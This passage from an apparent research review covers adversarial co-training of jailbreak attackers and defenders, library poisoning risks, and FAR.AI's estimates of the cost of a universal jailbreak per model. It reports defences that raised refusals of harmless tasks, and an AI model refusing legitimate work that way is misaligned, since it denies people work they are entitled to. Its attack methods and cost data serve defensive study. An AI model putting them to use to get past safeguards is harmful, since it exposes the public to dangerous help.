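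In one test, an adaptive attacker tried a long series of harmful goals and succeeded on 23.4% of them without a defence, compared with 9.4% when the library kept growing. When the library stopped growing after the first 100 goals, the attacker succeeded on 13.4%, so those 100 goals provided about 70% of the benefit. In another test, the defence also made the remaining jailbreaks harder to find, raising the median number of attempts from 3 to 11.5.

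The library can also accumulate bad policies. In one test, policies learned from harmful tasks raised refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 5.1%. When the library kept growing during harmless tasks, the model did slightly worse still, because the judge sometimes mistook a legitimate but unusual task for an attack and the system wrote a policy against it. Malware classifiers that train on their own verdicts have the same problem. Le and colleagues also note that earlier studies used planted memories to compromise agents that learn from experience, so the library could be a target for poisoning.

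### Attackers too weak to learn from

A defender can appear to improve only because its training opponent has stopped improving. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, found that the defender's training reward keeps rising when the attacker stalls, so a rising reward isn't enough to show real progress. They therefore measure progress against an outside attacker and past opponents. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on fixed attacks soon achieved almost perfect safety in training but did worse on new tests than the model trained through self-play.

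An attacker can stall by reusing one trick that works. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. When the defender also learned, through self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. Pahwa and colleagues try to prevent such repetition by training four attackers and four defenders at once. Every 50 rounds, they replace the weakest on each side with an altered copy of a stronger one or a blend of two. They give credit for being different as well as for winning.

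An attacker can also be too weak to start learning. Pahwa and colleagues mainly study attackers that hide security flaws in code changes. An attack counts only if the changed program still works and a real exploit succeeds against it. If every attempt at a task fails, they all earn zero, so training can't favor the better ones. The researchers therefore began co-training only once at least a quarter of the attacker's attempts produced a working attack.

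The best defender for small code changes reached a balanced accuracy of 64.8% (guessing gives 50%) on four programs held out from training. This was 5.5 points higher than the score from training on labelled examples. The method did better against jailbreaks, reducing the attack success rate from 36.0% to 4.6%, compared with 8.9% for WildGuard, an existing guard model.

### From trained attackers to live ones

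The attack success rates in this table come from different tests, so they don't show which method is best.

| Study | Attack success rate | Rounds of learning | Test | Legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man and colleagues | 78.4% to 14.1% | Four per side | New attacker model that reads every refusal | Tasks completed without an attack: 87.6% to 87.1% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41.3% to 0.2% | 430 training steps, then imitation | Attacker built on the defender's base model | Tasks completed without an attack: 77.9% to 80.5% |
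| Le and colleagues | 50.0% to 7.8% | After every successful attack | Existing attacker that refines its requests | Score on harmless tasks: 67.3% to 63.1% on one test, no change on two others |
| Pahwa and colleagues | 36.0% to 4.6% | Weakest replaced every 50 rounds | Judge that played no part in training | Accuracy score on a fixed test at least equal to WildGuard's |

Defenders tend to do best against the kind of attacker they trained with. Zhang and colleagues froze their finished defender and let one of their own attackers keep training against it, but the attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.6%. In an outside test, however, GPT-5.4, a model from another developer, succeeded in 14.1% of its attacks. The imitation step had reduced attack success from 25.8% to 0.2% in the researchers' own test, but only from 15.8% to 14.1% in the outside test. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker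 built on a different model could find weaknesses that theirs misses.

FORK did better against unfamiliar opponents. Its test attacker was a different model from its training attacker, and in settings that the guard had never seen, the success rate of a fixed set of attacks fell from 70.6% to 9.1%. The guard also reduced the share of harmless tasks that the agents completed there by about three percentage points. But no attacker trained specifically against the finished guard, and Man and colleagues say that one that did might find other failures.

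Real attackers have some disadvantages compared with trained attacker models. They can't see a model's private reasoning, and a developer may close their accounts after too many suspicious requests. But they can combine attacks in ways that a training environment doesn't allow, share what works, and keep trying for months against the same safeguard. Defenders are also worse off in actual use, because the developer first has to discover whether an attack succeeded. In training, a program or judge model reports this immediately.

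Co-training provides good evidence of the weaknesses it finds, but much weaker evidence that no others remain. It also shows that defenders can learn useful responses in a few rounds without refusing many more legitimate requests. None of these studies measures whether real attackers succeed less often after an update. A developer could investigate this by running old versions of its guards on timestamped records of real attacks, as researchers have done with spam filters.

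### What it costs to break a safeguard

Another measure of progress is how much work a jailbreak takes. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, reported that every leading model could still be jailbroken, but that for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. More capable models weren't necessarily harder to jailbreak, and Davies attributed the gains to developers' work on safeguards.

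In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares four models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Universal jailbreaks are reusable and succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or hacking. The researchers combined known techniques automatically, ran several hundred thousand prompts, and used the results to estimate the cost for an attacker with the same tools.

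| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas tested; $24 for hacking alone |

These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, the test used about 1,500 combined attacks and was deliberately easier than it could have been. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The two models that withstood the test might therefore also break for less than $14,000 if a skilled attacker adapted to their refusals.

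Like a new spam trick, a jailbreak is profitable only if it earns back its cost before the defender blocks it. Suppose a jailbreak earns $100 a day. If it cost $58, it would pay for itself on the first day, but if it cost $14,000, that would take 140 days. A developer who blocks each new jailbreak within a week would make the expensive one unprofitable but not the cheap one. However, someone who wants to cause mass harm may not care about profit, and $14,000 is not much money for an organized group.

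FAR.AI's researchers also argue that an attacker will probably try other models if one refuses. Help that all four models could give therefore cost at most $58 in July 2026, however much the other developers had spent on their safeguards.
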